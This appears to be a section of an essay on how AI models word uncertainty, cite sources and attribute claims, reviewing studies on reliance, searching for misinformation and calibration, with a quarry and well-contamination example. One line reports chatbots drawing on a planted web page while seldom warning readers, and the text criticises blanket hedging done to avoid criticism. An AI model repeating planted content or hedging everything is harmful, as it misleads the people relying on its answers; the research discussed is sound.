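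How an AI model words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from several studies that some kinds of uncertainty information help and others don't, and reports that people look for sources when they want to verify an answer. According to the research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help readers spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they offer weak support. Five links to newspapers that all printed the same campaign press release could easily have that effect.

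There is little evidence on whether warnings wear off. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study answered only eight questions, so it can't show how people react after months of use. The major chatbots already warn users that they make mistakes, but the researchers note that people often accept wrong answers anyway. Users may have stopped noticing the warning, or such a general warning may never have had much effect.

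These experiments tested scores, hedges and links, but not attributions like "a campaign group blames the quarry". Naming the accuser probably helps, because it tells the reader something specific about the claim. But readers who like the campaign might trust the accusation more, and others might dismiss it even if it is true.

### Telling readers to check for themselves

A cautious answer often ends by suggesting that the reader look the matter up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching online can make misinformation seem more believable. They showed Americans recent news articles, encouraged some of them to search online before judging whether an article was true, and compared their judgments with the majority verdict of six professional fact-checkers.

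| Study | Design | Increase in people rating a false article as true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As study 2, three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As study 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |

In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged one true changed their answer to false. In a fifth study, which recorded people's Google results, the effect was concentrated among those who saw lower-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues connect this with data voids.

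Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the content of misleading videos less credible after an internet search, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, and better corrections may have been available. Aslett and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it comes from several larger experiments, including two with separate control groups. But the articles in those experiments were false, and the quarry campaign may be right, so the experiments' percentages don't apply to the wells.

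Telling a resident to "please verify this information" would send them to search results that come mostly from the campaign group. It would be more helpful to link to the county's report and explain how to get a well tested.

### When caution misleads

Hedging every sentence can protect a model from criticism, but then readers can't tell measurements from accusations. Even a well-calibrated model can have this problem. If it states 70% confidence in each of ten claims and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell from its confidence which three are wrong.

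Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the questions used in training, the model scored 50% after ordinary training and 69% with the new reward, so its confidence had become informative, but it still often gave the wrong answer more confidence. Warnings also need to be selective, but Google's quality banner was too selective and almost never appeared. Chatbots in Guerra and colleagues' experiment warned readers in only about a quarter of the answers that used a planted page.

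"Both sides say" can also mislead by making an established result look like one party's allegation. Suppose a model writes, "Campaigners say there is nitrate in the wells, but the quarry company disputes their claims," when the county measured the nitrate and the company disputes only its cause. A resident with a contaminated well might ignore the warning. Deciding which claims need attributing takes judgement, and a company that wants to delay action can create the appearance of a dispute just by issuing a denial.

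The sentence about who wrote the pages can also be unfair. Some readers will take "most pages come from the campaign group" to mean that the group is untrustworthy, when it may just have cared enough to write about the wells. The model answer is meant to avoid this by saying only that the number of pages isn't evidence.

If a user wants a short answer, the model can leave that sentence out, as long as it still reports the county's test and names the parties. If the county had never tested the water, the short answer should instead say that nobody independent has investigated.
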